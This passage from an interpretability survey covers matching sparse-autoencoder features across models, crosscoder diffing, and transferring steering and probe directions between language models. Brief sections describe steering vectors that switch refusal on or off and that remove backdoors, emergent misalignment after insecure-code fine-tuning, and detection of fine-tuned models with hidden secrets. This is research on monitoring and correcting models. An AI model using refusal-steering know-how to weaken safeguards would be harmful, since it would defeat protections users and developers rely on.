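Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the cutoff that decides which latents fire. Li's SAEs keep the 32 highest-scoring latents on each token and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change in scores can switch a latent off. Combinations of the other seed's latents scored 0.85 on the connections between one seed's active latents when they could draw on all latents, but 0.47 when they could use only those active on that token. Adding back the tenth of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, whereas adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. If a latent appears inactive in the target, its score before the cutoff is therefore worth checking.

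One-to-many matching needs a stricter control, because a researcher who can combine enough latents can fit almost anything. Li found that the matched combinations did better than random combinations of equally few latents for every pair of SAEs. In a test of concept identity, researchers should also limit the number of latents in advance.

### Are features arranged alike in different models?

If matched features are also arranged similarly in each model, that is further evidence that they correspond. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this for pairs of models with the same tokeniser. They matched latents by activation correlation and kept a pair only if the two latents shared at least one keyword among their five most strongly activating tokens. They also dropped many-to-one matches and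 latents that fired mainly on spaces or punctuation. These filters usually left about 20% of the pairs.

They then compared the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs in two ways. The first, SVCCA, finds the main directions of variation in each set of vectors and measures how well linear combinations of them correlate. The second, representational similarity analysis (RSA), measures the distance between every two latents in one model and checks whether their counterparts in the other model are similarly near or far apart. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70 and the RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.009 and almost zero for random pairings.

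These results are evidence of a common structure, because the pairing used activations and the scores used decoder vectors. But rotating or stretching the space does not change the SVCCA score, so a high score does not mean that the distances between features match. The much lower RSA score suggests they match only loosely. Both scores cover only the minority of latents that already had a plausible counterpart.

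Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents that each covered one topic. Between middle layers of Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, the SVCCA score was 0.83 for 24 latents about emotions and 0.72 for 32 about countries. Shuffling the pairs within each group lowered the scores to about 0.15, so the scores depend on how the latents are paired. But between the first and second generations of Gemma 2B, the score for countries was 0.39, which was not significantly higher than with shuffled pairs (p = 0.07).

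Lan and colleagues' same-model test shows why the ceiling must be measured with SAEs of the same quality as those in the cross-model comparison. Two SAEs trained on Pythia-70m with different seeds had an average SVCCA score of only 0.376 at matching layers. Using this score as the ceiling for two different Gemma models would wrongly imply that they are more alike than Pythia-70m is to itself. Lan and colleagues attributed the low scores largely to limited training, since they had trained these two SAEs on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public Pythia SAEs.

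### Structural and semantic features

Some kinds of feature carry over between models more reliably than others. Chen and colleagues separated structural features from semantic ones by having a language model rewrite sentences to keep their structure but change their meaning. For instance, "She packed socks, boots, and gloves" might become "He sold lamps, chairs, and rugs." A latent for the last comma in a list would fire on both sentences, while a latent for clothing would fire only on the first. They classed latents that fired on every version as structural and the rest as semantic.

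Chen and colleagues then used their fitted maps to transfer the SAE from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. For each token, they multiplied a latent's value by how much its vector contributes to predicting the actual next token, and correlated this product between the two models. Most structural latents had fairly high correlations. Many semantic latents had correlations near the top of the range, but many others were near the bottom. The researchers suggest that the larger model may use its extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings, while the structural part of the space stays similar.

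An average over all latents would hide this division. If a researcher wants to carry over a semantic feature, such as one for deception, that feature needs to be tested separately, because a good average for the whole SAE is only weak evidence that it transferred.

The evidence is limited, however, to one pair of small, old models, and the semantic class includes every latent that failed to fire consistently, whatever the reason. The measure also combines what activates a latent with what the latent promotes, so a low correlation could mean that the carried latent still detects the right concept but its output vector has changed.

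### Whether a label survives new text

A language model labels most SAE latents by writing a short description based on the passages that activate each one most strongly. Paulo and Belrose scored such descriptions by how well they separated 100 passages that activated the latent from 100 that did not. This tests whether a description predicts activation, but if the non-activating passages are ordinary text, few will closely resemble the activating ones, so a description that is too broad can score well.

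Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels on texts with the same meaning but different forms. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without changing a word. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian in both alphabets, added paraphrases that native speakers had checked, and ran them all through Gemma 3 27B with public SAEs and labels.

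The sets of active latents did reflect meaning. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it had an average Jaccard index of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. To test the labels, Karne selected latents whose labels described content and which had fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. The table gives the share of cases in which the latent then failed to fire on another version of that sentence:

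| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

For example, a latent labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on three versions of a sentence about a Polish skier but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. A user could not tell this from the label.

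The results for English and Russian look better than they should because the latents were selected from those that had already fired on a sentence in each language. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets does not have this problem. At layer 16 the latents miss both alphabets about equally often, but at layer 53 they miss Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. Karne suggests that the model saw less Serbian in Cyrillic during training.

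Some of the misses may be less serious than they look. Karne recorded only the latents active on the last token, and used SAEs with just 10 to 20 active latents, so a related latent may have fired instead of the expected one. The study also counts only failures to fire, not false alarms on texts that resemble the concept but lack it.

Karne did not carry labels between models, but the results matter for anyone who does. If a carried latent misses 30% of Serbian sentences in both the source and the target, the feature has kept its meaning and the label was too broad from the start. Researchers who test only the target could mistake this for a failure of transfer. They should therefore run every test text through both models and judge the transfer by the difference.

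### Features that seem to belong to one model

Researchers also claim the opposite, that a feature exists in only one of two models. The evidence usually comes from the lengths of a crosscoder latent's two decoder vectors. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, sort latents by

Δ = ½ [ 1 + (|d_chat| − |d_base|) / max(|d_chat|, |d_base|) ]

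and call a latent base-only if Δ is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9.

Minder and colleagues found that many chat-only latents are products of the training objective. The original crosscoder keeps its code sparse with an L1 penalty, which for each latent is

λf(|d_base| + |d_chat|)

where f is the latent's value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This can produce false chat-only latents in two ways.

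The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and fix f = 1 and λ = 0.4. For the base model, training picks the vector length s that minimises

(0.15 − s)² + 0.4s

For the base model, the best length is s = 0, because any greater length would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error. For the chat model, the best length is 0.8. So Δ = 1 and the latent counts as chat-only, although the base model also has a weaker representation of the concept.

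The second is latent decoupling. If both models represent a concept equally strongly, the crosscoder can use either one shared latent or two latents that fire together, one with a vector only for the base model and one with a vector only for the chat model. Both options give the same reconstructions and total penalty, so training does not favour the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only latents whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

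To detect both problems, they measure how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model. This method, latent scaling, finds the multiplier β_base that minimises

Σ |β f d_chat − h_base|²

over many tokens, and then β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations. The ratio β_base/β_chat should be near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. It is 0.15 in the shrinkage example and 1 in the decoupling example. Applying the method separately to the crosscoder's errors and to its reconstructions shows which problem has occurred.

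A crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed this test. Training with BatchTopK instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest latent values in each batch and does not penalise the length of the vectors. Using two latents for one concept then takes up two of the limited places. Most of the chat-only latents from this crosscoder passed the test, including latents for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's own feelings.

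Minder and colleagues found separate support for the remedy by adding selected latents' chat vectors to the base model's activations and running the result through the rest of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents that Δ ranked as most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions near the start of an answer, compared with 6% for the other half. With the L1 penalty, ranking by Δ did not pick out the more important latents. Even a truly chat-only latent may not represent a new concept, because the method cannot distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that now fires in different situations.

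A crosscoder can also miss real differences because its objective favours shared latents, especially after narrow fine-tuning, which may cause changes too rare and too small to affect the reconstruction error much. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) therefore added a term to the objective that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations without the shared latents. They tested it on ten fine-tuned models with known peculiarities, such as a false belief or a word to keep secret. For each model, they found latents that changed the relevant behaviour when used for steering, whereas existing crosscoders did not find latents with comparable effects. If an ordinary crosscoder finds no latents exclusive to one model, that is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning changed nothing.

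Comparisons between separately trained models are harder still. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared an ordinary five-layer transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers concluded that the standard crosscoder overestimates what the models have in common.

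The cosine alone does not show this, since corresponding vectors can be at right angles even in two networks that compute the same thing, as in the quarter-turn example. Chaudhari and colleagues then used a crosscoder in which some latents must have the same vector in both models. This assumes that the models share coordinates, which separately trained models need not do. They found 3,226 latents specific to the ordinary model, 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model and 18,940 shared. There were no clear gaps between the three groups, and I would not read much into these counts.

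Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama and Qwen and found that one latent reserved for Qwen controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, while one reserved for Llama controlled claims of American superiority. The Qwen latent appeared in all five training runs, which varied the random seed and the number of reserved latents. The Llama latent appeared in four runs, and narrower latents for particular Chinese political positions appeared in only two or three. Failing to find a difference in one run is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Most of the reserved latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

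Jiralerspong and Bricken also limit what "exclusive" means. The result for Qwen implies only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart of Qwen's direction, so Llama may still have a concept of alignment with the Party.

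## Testing causal effect

A feature can respond to the same concept in two models but affect the output of only one, as in the toy case where the target gave the French coordinate no weight. To learn what a carried tool does, researchers have to intervene with it in the target and measure how the output changes. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) used learned maps to carry steering vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input. Later studies compared carried vectors with random ones, with conflicting results on how much of the effect depends on the particular direction.

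### The protocol

1. Before testing anything in the target, fix the layer, the strengths, the prompts and the outcome, such as the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.
2. Run the target with no intervention, then with the native direction, the carried direction and several control directions of equal length.
3. Repeat this at a range of strengths, checking each time that the model still writes coherent text.

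Without the coherence check, an intervention meant to stop a model from flattering its users or inserting unwanted code could seem to work when it has only made the model write nonsense.

Recovery is the carried direction's effect as a share of the native direction's effect:

recovery = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0)

Here E is the outcome under each intervention and E_0 is the outcome with none. Suppose a target model refuses 2% of harmless requests with no intervention, 92% with its native direction and 50.6% with a carried direction. Recovery is then (50.6 − 2)/(92 − 2) = 48.6/90, or 54%.

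Now suppose that a random direction of the same length raises refusal to 47%. Recovery is still 54%, but nearly all of the carried direction's effect is now what any disturbance would produce. Measured from the random direction, its share of the native direction's advantage is

(50.6 − 47) / (92 − 47) = 3.6/45 = 8%

Recovery also becomes unstable when the native direction has little effect. If a target refuses 2% of harmless requests when left alone, 4% with its native direction and 7% with a carried one, the formula gives 5/2, or 250%. With 100 requests, these rates differ by only a few replies, which could be due to chance.

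An intervention can succeed in four ways, each more demanding than the one before. For a refusal direction they would look like this:

| Outcome | What researchers would observe |
|---|---|
| Any effect | The refusal rate changes |
| Right sign | Adding the direction raises refusal, and subtracting it lowers refusal |
| Predicted size | Refusal rises by the number of points forecast from the source |
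| Predicted side effects | The model's other outputs also change as forecast |

### Choosing the controls

The simplest control is a random vector of the same length. Many studies also use a random vector made exactly orthogonal to the native direction, but this adds little because a random vector in so many dimensions is already nearly orthogonal to it.

A random vector may be too weak a control. Armstrong and colleagues estimated that activations on their prompts vary in only about 18 to 24 independent directions, in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Most of a random vector therefore lies in directions where activations vary little, and later layers may hardly respond to it. A stricter control is to apply the same map used for the real tool to a random direction in the source. Another is to scramble the map itself, as *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures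 in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) did with random rotations.

Pushes of equal length along different directions can disturb a model by different amounts, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at an equal side effect. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences with and without the push, then recorded each direction's steering effect at the strength where this divergence reached a fixed value. This prevents a direction from scoring higher just because it disturbs the model more, although two directions with the same effect on neutral text could still disrupt the task by different amounts.

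In one of their experiments, they steered three models towards saying "I don't know" on questions that the models answered wrongly and inconsistently. The native direction raised the share of such replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, and the rise in Qwen was 30% of the native effect. Directions carried between the models had 30% to 79% of the native effect, so the weakest of these may be little better than random directions.

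### Comparing across strengths

Recovery also depends on the strength at which researchers measure it. The effect of steering usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. Suppose that a native direction at strength α has α⁴/(1 + α⁴) of its maximum effect. A carried direction lies 37 degrees away from it, and only the part along the native direction does anything. Since the cosine of 37 degrees is 0.8, the carried direction acts like the native one at 80% of the strength:

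| Strength | Native effect | Carried effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 2.5% | 42% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 29.1% | 58% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 86.8% | 92% |

The same carried direction could support a claim of poor, moderate or excellent transfer. A more stable summary is that the direction needs 1.25 times the strength to reach half the maximum effect.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found this problem in real models. Pinto kept the model and the direction the same but changed the setting from ordinary chat to an agent, in which the model works through a task with tools. Researchers had summarised such a change by the ratio of the steering effect in the agent to the effect in chat. For Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio ran from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on the steering strength, and for one behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B it ran from 10.05 to 0.84. In all five cases Pinto could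 score, the direction seemed stronger in the agent than in chat at one strength and weaker at another.

Pinto instead compared the strengths that gave half of the maximum effect. Gemma-3-12B needed 62% as much strength in the agent setting as in chat, while Llama needed 121%. Even this measure fails if the strengths go too high. For OLMo-2-7B in the agent setting, the measured response rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30, then fell to about zero at 43 as the text became incoherent. The fitted curve put the halfway point at 37, past the peak, and so produced a large shift between the two settings that the raw data contradicted. Pinto excluded this case from the results.

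### Steering refusal across 11 models

Armstrong and colleagues ran the largest test of carried steering, on the same 11 models and 110 ordered pairs as their study of fitted maps. In each source model, they computed a difference-of-means refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They carried this direction through a ridge map and added it to every token at the target's middle layer, then tested whether the target refused 64 new harmless requests. For Qwen2.5-72B they used a layer three quarters of the way through, because the model's own direction had no effect earlier.

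Harmless requests are a good way to test a refusal direction because a damaged model is unlikely to refuse them by accident. When Llama-3.1-70B received a direction from Qwen2.5-7B through a map fitted on ordinary questions, it still answered a request to name three jobs in computer programming. With a map also fitted on relevant prompts, it replied, "I can't help with that information," the same reply it gave with its own direction.

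For each target model, Armstrong and colleagues used the lowest of five steering strengths at which the native direction made the model refuse at least half of the harmless requests. They excluded Mistral-7B as a target because it refused only 9% of harmful requests without steering, which left 100 pairs for this test.

The table gives the average results for refusal and for two tools that only read the target's activations. The figures are recoveries, except those for sentiment, which are accuracies. The native sentiment probe scores 89.5%.

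| Data used to fit the map | Refusal steering | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| The same nine domains, plus relevant prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
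| Control: random direction | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |
| Control: random source direction, carried | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The relevant prompts for refusal were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, unlabelled. Far fewer would have been enough, because with 16 of each, average recovery was also 102% and 97% of 500 runs recovered at least 80%. Recovery exceeds 100% because Armstrong and colleagues scaled activations slightly differently when building the native and carried directions.

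With the map fitted on ordinary questions, recovery averaged 54% but varied widely between targets, from 12% for Qwen2.5-7B to 81% for Gemma 2 2B. It was only slightly higher within model families (58%) than across them (53%). Researchers without relevant prompts can still choose the source model carefully. Armstrong and colleagues put mapped activations from each source into the target and picked the source that changed the target's predictions least on ordinary text. This raised average recovery to 67%, compared with 80% for the best source in hindsight.

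Armstrong and colleagues also measured the whole range of strengths, for one run of the experiment. Averaged over the ten targets, refusal of harmless requests was:

| Strength | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native direction | 2% | 9% | 27% | 66% | 88% | 74% |
| Carried, with relevant prompts | 2% | 10% | 28% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| Carried, ordinary questions only | 2% | 7% | 21% | 45% | 62% | 53% |
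| Random source direction, carried | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 2% |

Measured by the area under these curves, recovery is 67% for the map fitted on ordinary questions and 95% with relevant prompts. The 54% figure is probably lower because it comes from the strength at which the native direction first passes the halfway mark. The curve is steep there, so a slightly weaker push has a much smaller effect. Random directions have almost no effect at any strength, so the effect on refusal is specific to the carried direction.

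The transferred direction recovers 102%, but the target's own direction, built from just 16 prompts of each kind, recovers 97%, so the transfer saves no labelling. Armstrong and colleagues take the transfer as evidence that the two models' mechanisms correspond, but the map was fitted on harmful prompts, so it is open to the earlier objection about violent wording. The 54% recovery, from a map fitted without those prompts, is better evidence of a shared direction.

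### Tools that read but never steer

The correctness and sentiment tools in the same study do not change the target's activations. To build the correctness direction, Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one for each of 50 labelled questions, then averaged the differences. In the target, they scored each candidate answer by how far its activation extended along the carried direction, and chose the highest-scoring one. The sentiment probe classifies film reviews as positive or negative in much the same way. Success with either tool is evidence of concept identity, but does not show what would happen if researchers added the direction to the target's activations.

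The figures for ARC are strongly negative because of the baseline. Zero recovery is set at the accuracy a model gets by choosing the answer it assigns the highest probability, and that accuracy is far above chance on these questions. Using a random direction gives roughly chance accuracy, so its recovery is well below zero.

Carrying a tool is more useful here than it is for refusal. Without labels, the best method Armstrong and colleagues found within the target used the main direction along which its activations varied. For sentiment, this was about 22 percentage points less accurate than the native probe, while the carried probe matched the native one. A probe carried using only 10 unlabelled reviews was also 9 percentage points more accurate than one built in the target from 10 labelled reviews.

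A direction that detects a concept well may still be poor at steering the model. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means at the same level of side effect, even within one model. Across models, as described earlier, carried probes also usually kept more of the native tool's performance than carried steering directions did. Part of this gap arises because probes were scored by AUC, which cannot exceed 1, and the native probes were close to that limit. When Sadeghi and Becker converted AUC to the distance between the two groups' average scores, in units of their spread, carried probes kept 65% to 79% of the native probes' distance. This was still more than the steering directions kept in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

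### When random directions work as well

Syed (2026) reached a much less favourable result in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. Syed fine-tuned four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on examples of insecure code. Such training can cause misbehaviour on unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Syed measured how many of 115 replies to prompts mostly unrelated to programming contained code or references to insecure code.

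For each of four models, Syed computed a direction by subtracting the original model's average final-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's. Subtracting this direction from the fine-tuned model's activations reduced the number of replies with code by 21 to 51. In three of the models, random directions of equal length reduced it by at most 2. In Gemma, the fourth, one random direction reduced it at least half as much as the real direction did, while three others did not, so a single random control can mislead.

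Syed then used ridge maps to carry the directions between models. In six of the 12 ordered pairs, the carried direction substantially reduced the count, by 13 to 46 replies. The largest reduction came from carrying Qwen's direction into Llama, where the count fell from 79 to 33. Llama's own direction had reduced it by 51, so Qwen's recovered about 90% of that effect. But in all six pairs, a random direction of equal length had at least half the effect of the carried one, and in five of them an orthogonal direction did too. Syed concludes that the carried directions affect behaviour, but not because of the particular direction.

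The control results are published only as passes or failures, and a carried direction fails if a random direction has at least half its effect. In Llama, the carried direction would fail whether a random direction removed code from 23 replies or from 46. Half of the effect would be specific to the carried direction in the first case, and none of it in the second. Syed describes the effects as comparable, which suggests something closer to the second case.

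Controls had almost no effect in Armstrong and colleagues' study but a large effect in Syed's. Several differences between the two studies could explain this, but neither study tests whether they do.

- **The map's data.** Armstrong and colleagues fitted their main map on 5,400 prompts, while Syed used the same 115 prompts for finding, mapping and testing the directions. By the coverage argument, a map fitted on so few prompts may distort the direction badly. This would explain a weak carried direction, but not a strong random one.
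- **The layer.** Syed intervened at the final layer, on the last token of the prompt. No later layer reads that activation, so the push can directly change only the first token of the reply, and the rest only through that token. Many different disturbances might replace a first token that leads to code.
- **The behaviour.** A model can avoid writing unwanted code in countless ways, but it has to produce a particular kind of reply to refuse a harmless request. Suppression is therefore easier to achieve by accident. Even so, random directions hardly reduced the code when they had the same length as the native direction.
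- **The length of the push.** In Qwen, random directions as long as its own vector changed at most 2 replies. Random directions as long as the vector carried from Gemma removed code from at least 22, in the same model and at the same layer. The carried vector may simply have been much longer, and long enough for any direction to disrupt the reply.

The push length seems the most promising explanation, because it would account for the difference between Syed's two sets of controls. Shortening every carried vector to the native vector's length would test it. Moving the intervention to a middle layer would test the effect of the layer, and separately fitting the map on thousands of prompts would test the effect of the map's data.

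Model size is a less likely explanation. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal found in *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026) that steering across architectures works for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and works less well in smaller models. Two of Syed's models are below that size, but so are two of the target models in the 11-model study, and those two recovered 97% and 102% with relevant prompts.

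### Uneven transfer between related models

Steering vectors carried from one model to another can also fail within the same model family. Chen and colleagues say in their abstract that carried probes and steering vectors can effectively recover the performance of native ones, but their results for steering the language of a reply are much less consistent. For Bulgarian and English, a native vector in Gemma 2 2B succeeded 31% of the time, while a vector carried from Gemma 2 9B succeeded 1% of the time. For Czech and English, the figures were 42% and 2%. The success rate without steering was zero in both cases, so the carried vectors recovered only 3% and 5% of the native vectors' effect.

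Chen and colleagues found that transfer tended to work better for languages that appear more often in a large sample of web text. This fits the coverage argument, since a map fitted on mostly English text is fitted on few activations for Bulgarian or Czech. But the models also learn rare languages less well, and the correlation cannot separate these two causes. An average over languages would be weak evidence of whether a vector for any one of them had transferred.

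Further training can weaken a steering direction too. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar studied cognitive biases such as neglecting base rates, using 470 test items in 11 categories. They report that a direction that controls bias in an instruction-tuned model does not transfer cleanly to a sibling distilled for reasoning, at least when added continuously at a fixed strength. Tsatsos found that probes for harmful requests still worked in distilled models. Because the two studies concern different concepts, they cannot show that distillation preserves probes better than steering. Still, a probe that works after distillation is not enough reason to expect that steering will too.

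### Whether the particular vector matters

Random controls also do not show how specific a carried vector is. A vector might help a model answer a question because it contains information about that question, or because it pushes towards a certain answer whatever the question. In *Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026) designed a control that can distinguish between these explanations.

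In one set of experiments, a model reads a short story with each of two possible continuations, and the researchers take the difference between its activations as a vector. They use a map to transfer this vector into a second model, which has also read the story and has to choose an answer. They then replace the vector with one of equal length from another story with the same correct label. If the original vector helps the second model more than the replacement does, the benefit depends on which story the vector came from.

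The first task was to judge whether an action in a story followed a social norm. In a group of a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen model, the story's own vector raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 1.91 more than the replacement did, making the odds about 6.8 times as high as with the replacement. Accuracy was 93.5% with the story's own vector, 84.9% with the replacement and 85.9% with no intervention.

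The result was different in a second group, which consisted of three models based on Qwen. A story's own vector did no better than a generic vector averaged over other stories with the same answer (a difference of −0.01), although the generic vector raised the log-odds by 1.98 compared with no intervention. With only random controls, researchers might have counted this group as a success, even though the effect came from a general push towards the right answer.

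The second task was to choose the sensible ending of a four-sentence story. In the Qwen group, the story's own vector was better than the replacement by 0.23 in log-odds (a factor of 1.25 in the odds), but accuracy was no higher (95.1% against 95.8% for the replacement). In the mixed group, the difference was 0.12, and its interval included zero. The particular vector therefore mattered in only some combinations of models and task.

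Xie and colleagues used the correct answers to decide which way each vector should point, so their results do not show that the vectors transfer the answer from one model to another. The design is still useful for testing fixed steering directions. To check a transferred refusal direction, for example, researchers could put a sentiment or formality direction through the same map and see whether it also makes the target model refuse.

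### Predicting size and side effects

Recovery does not test whether the size of an effect in the target model could be predicted from the source model. Armstrong and colleagues chose how strongly to push each target model by first testing its native direction. The chosen strengths ranged from 0.1 times the typical activation length in Gemma 2 27B to 0.8 times in Llama-3.1-8B. A rule that the same relative strength has the same effect in every model would therefore have failed badly.

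Prediction is difficult even when the model and the direction stay the same. Pinto preregistered a method for forecasting how the effective strength would shift between chat and agent settings, and reported that it failed. None of these studies shows that anyone can reliably forecast the size of a steering effect in a new model from the source model alone.

Side effects are more promising. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, estimate them from the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in an activation at one layer changes the model's final activation. They average this matrix over many texts to get J. If u_t is the vector of output weights for word t, then

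v_t = Jᵀu_t

is the direction at the earlier layer that most increases the score of word t. Pushing along the direction for another word, s, should change the score of t by about

Δz_t ≈ (αr/σ) v_t · v_s/|v_s|

where α is the strength, r the typical length of an activation and σ the factor by which the model rescales its final activation. One formula gives both the main effect and the side effects.

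For example, suppose αr/σ is 0.5 and the vectors for "dog", "puppy" and "carburettor" are (3, 0), (2.4, 1) and (−0.3, 2). Pushing along the "dog" direction raises the score for "dog" by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, raises "puppy" by 1.2 and lowers "carburettor" by 0.15. A vector that raised all three scores equally might pass a test of the main effect, but it would not be specific to "dog".

To test whether the side effects of steering carry over between models, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between two models' word vectors on 6,000 words. They used it to carry the vectors for 300 other words into the second model, and measured how steering with each one changed the probabilities of 2,499 further words. Across 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, these changes had an average rank correlation with those produced by the target model's own vector of 0.78 at middle depth and 0.72 in late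 layers. A ridge map did somewhat better (0.85 and 0.78), while rotations fitted on mismatched words gave correlations of about zero.

These correlations compare a carried and a native vector within the same target, so they do not show that side effects observed in the source will occur in the target. When Murphy and Brostow steered each model with its own vector for a word, the side effects in the two models correlated at only 0.44 to 0.45, or 0.62 to 0.68 for directions built from average activations. Researchers who want to predict a carried vector's side effects should therefore measure or calculate them in the target.

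The hardest transfers in the study were between language models and image classifiers trained without text. Carried vectors raised the score of the intended word or class on average in all 437 pairs, in both directions, but the effect was 20% to 23% as large as that of the native vector. When a language model's vector steered a classifier, about two thirds of the rise also went to closely related classes. The intended class rose more than all of its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. A carried vector for one breed of dog might therefore steer the classifier towards dogs in general more than towards that breed.

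## Reading results when the criteria disagree

Most of the studies described so far applied only one or two of the three tests. *SharedSAE* applied all three to a single dictionary of 32,768 latents, built for four base models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The dictionary did well on reconstruction fidelity and concept identity, but less well on causal effect.

### One dictionary for four models

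Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four encoders score the same list of latents. The training data are 3.9 million aligned stretches of web text, with activations from about 85% of the way through each model. For each stretch, training goes like this:

1. Each encoder scores every latent, which gives one code per model.
2. The algorithm divides each code by its length, adds the four codes together and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals. Half of the time, one randomly chosen model selects the 128 latents alone.
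3. Each decoder reconstructs its own model's activation from that model's values for the selected latents.
4. Each decoder also reconstructs its model's activation from every other model's values, after rescaling them.
5. Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to reduce both kinds of reconstruction error.

Dividing by length matters because typical activation lengths differ by a factor of about a thousand between the models. Suppose only one latent can be kept, and two models have the codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 600, 800). The raw total is (3, 604, 800), which selects the third latent, even though the first model doesn't use it. Dividing the codes by their lengths, 5 and 1,000, gives a total of (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), which selects the second latent, used by both models. In a test run without this step, Gemma had 93% of the vote.

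The turns in which one model selects alone prepare the dictionary for normal use, when only one model is running. When Gemma selected alone, the dictionary explained 73% of the variance in Gemma's activations with these turns and 16% without them. All results below are for models selecting alone.

On average, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained on one model each. Loss recovered was also close, at 95.7% against 96.3%. The gap was larger for Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions, which averaged 0.33 for the shared dictionary and 0.27 for the dedicated SAEs. For Qwen3, the figures were 0.31 and 0.19. The shared dictionary's fidelity therefore passes by most standards, but a researcher who needs to reproduce Qwen3's predictions closely would do better with the dedicated SAE.

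For concept identity, the researchers checked whether the models select the same latents for the same text and give them similar values:

| Measure | Shared dictionary | Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents that all four models select for a token, out of 128 | 59 | – | about 3 |
| Positions in common among a latent's 50 strongest, for a pair of models | 31.5 | 13.5 | 0 |
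| Correlation between a latent's values in two models | 0.79 | 0.43 | about 0 |

For comparison, latents from two SAEs trained on Qwen3 with different seeds had a typical best-match correlation of 0.77. The shared dictionary's latents therefore match across four models about as well as latents from separate SAEs match within one model.

The researchers also tested whether labels carry over between models. A language model wrote labels for 100 latents, and the researchers scored each label in each of the four models for clarity, meaning how specific and unambiguous it is. They kept labels that scored at least 0.9 in one model and averaged their scores over all four. The average was 0.85 for labels written from examples the models had selected jointly, and 0.89 for the clearest labels written from a single model's examples. Both averages include the model in which the label qualified, so the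 average for the other three must be slightly lower.

Only 17% of the joint labels and 30% of the single-model labels reached the threshold. The low rates seem to reflect a weakness of automatic labelling rather than of sharing, because only 4% to 10% of the labels for the dedicated SAEs reached it.

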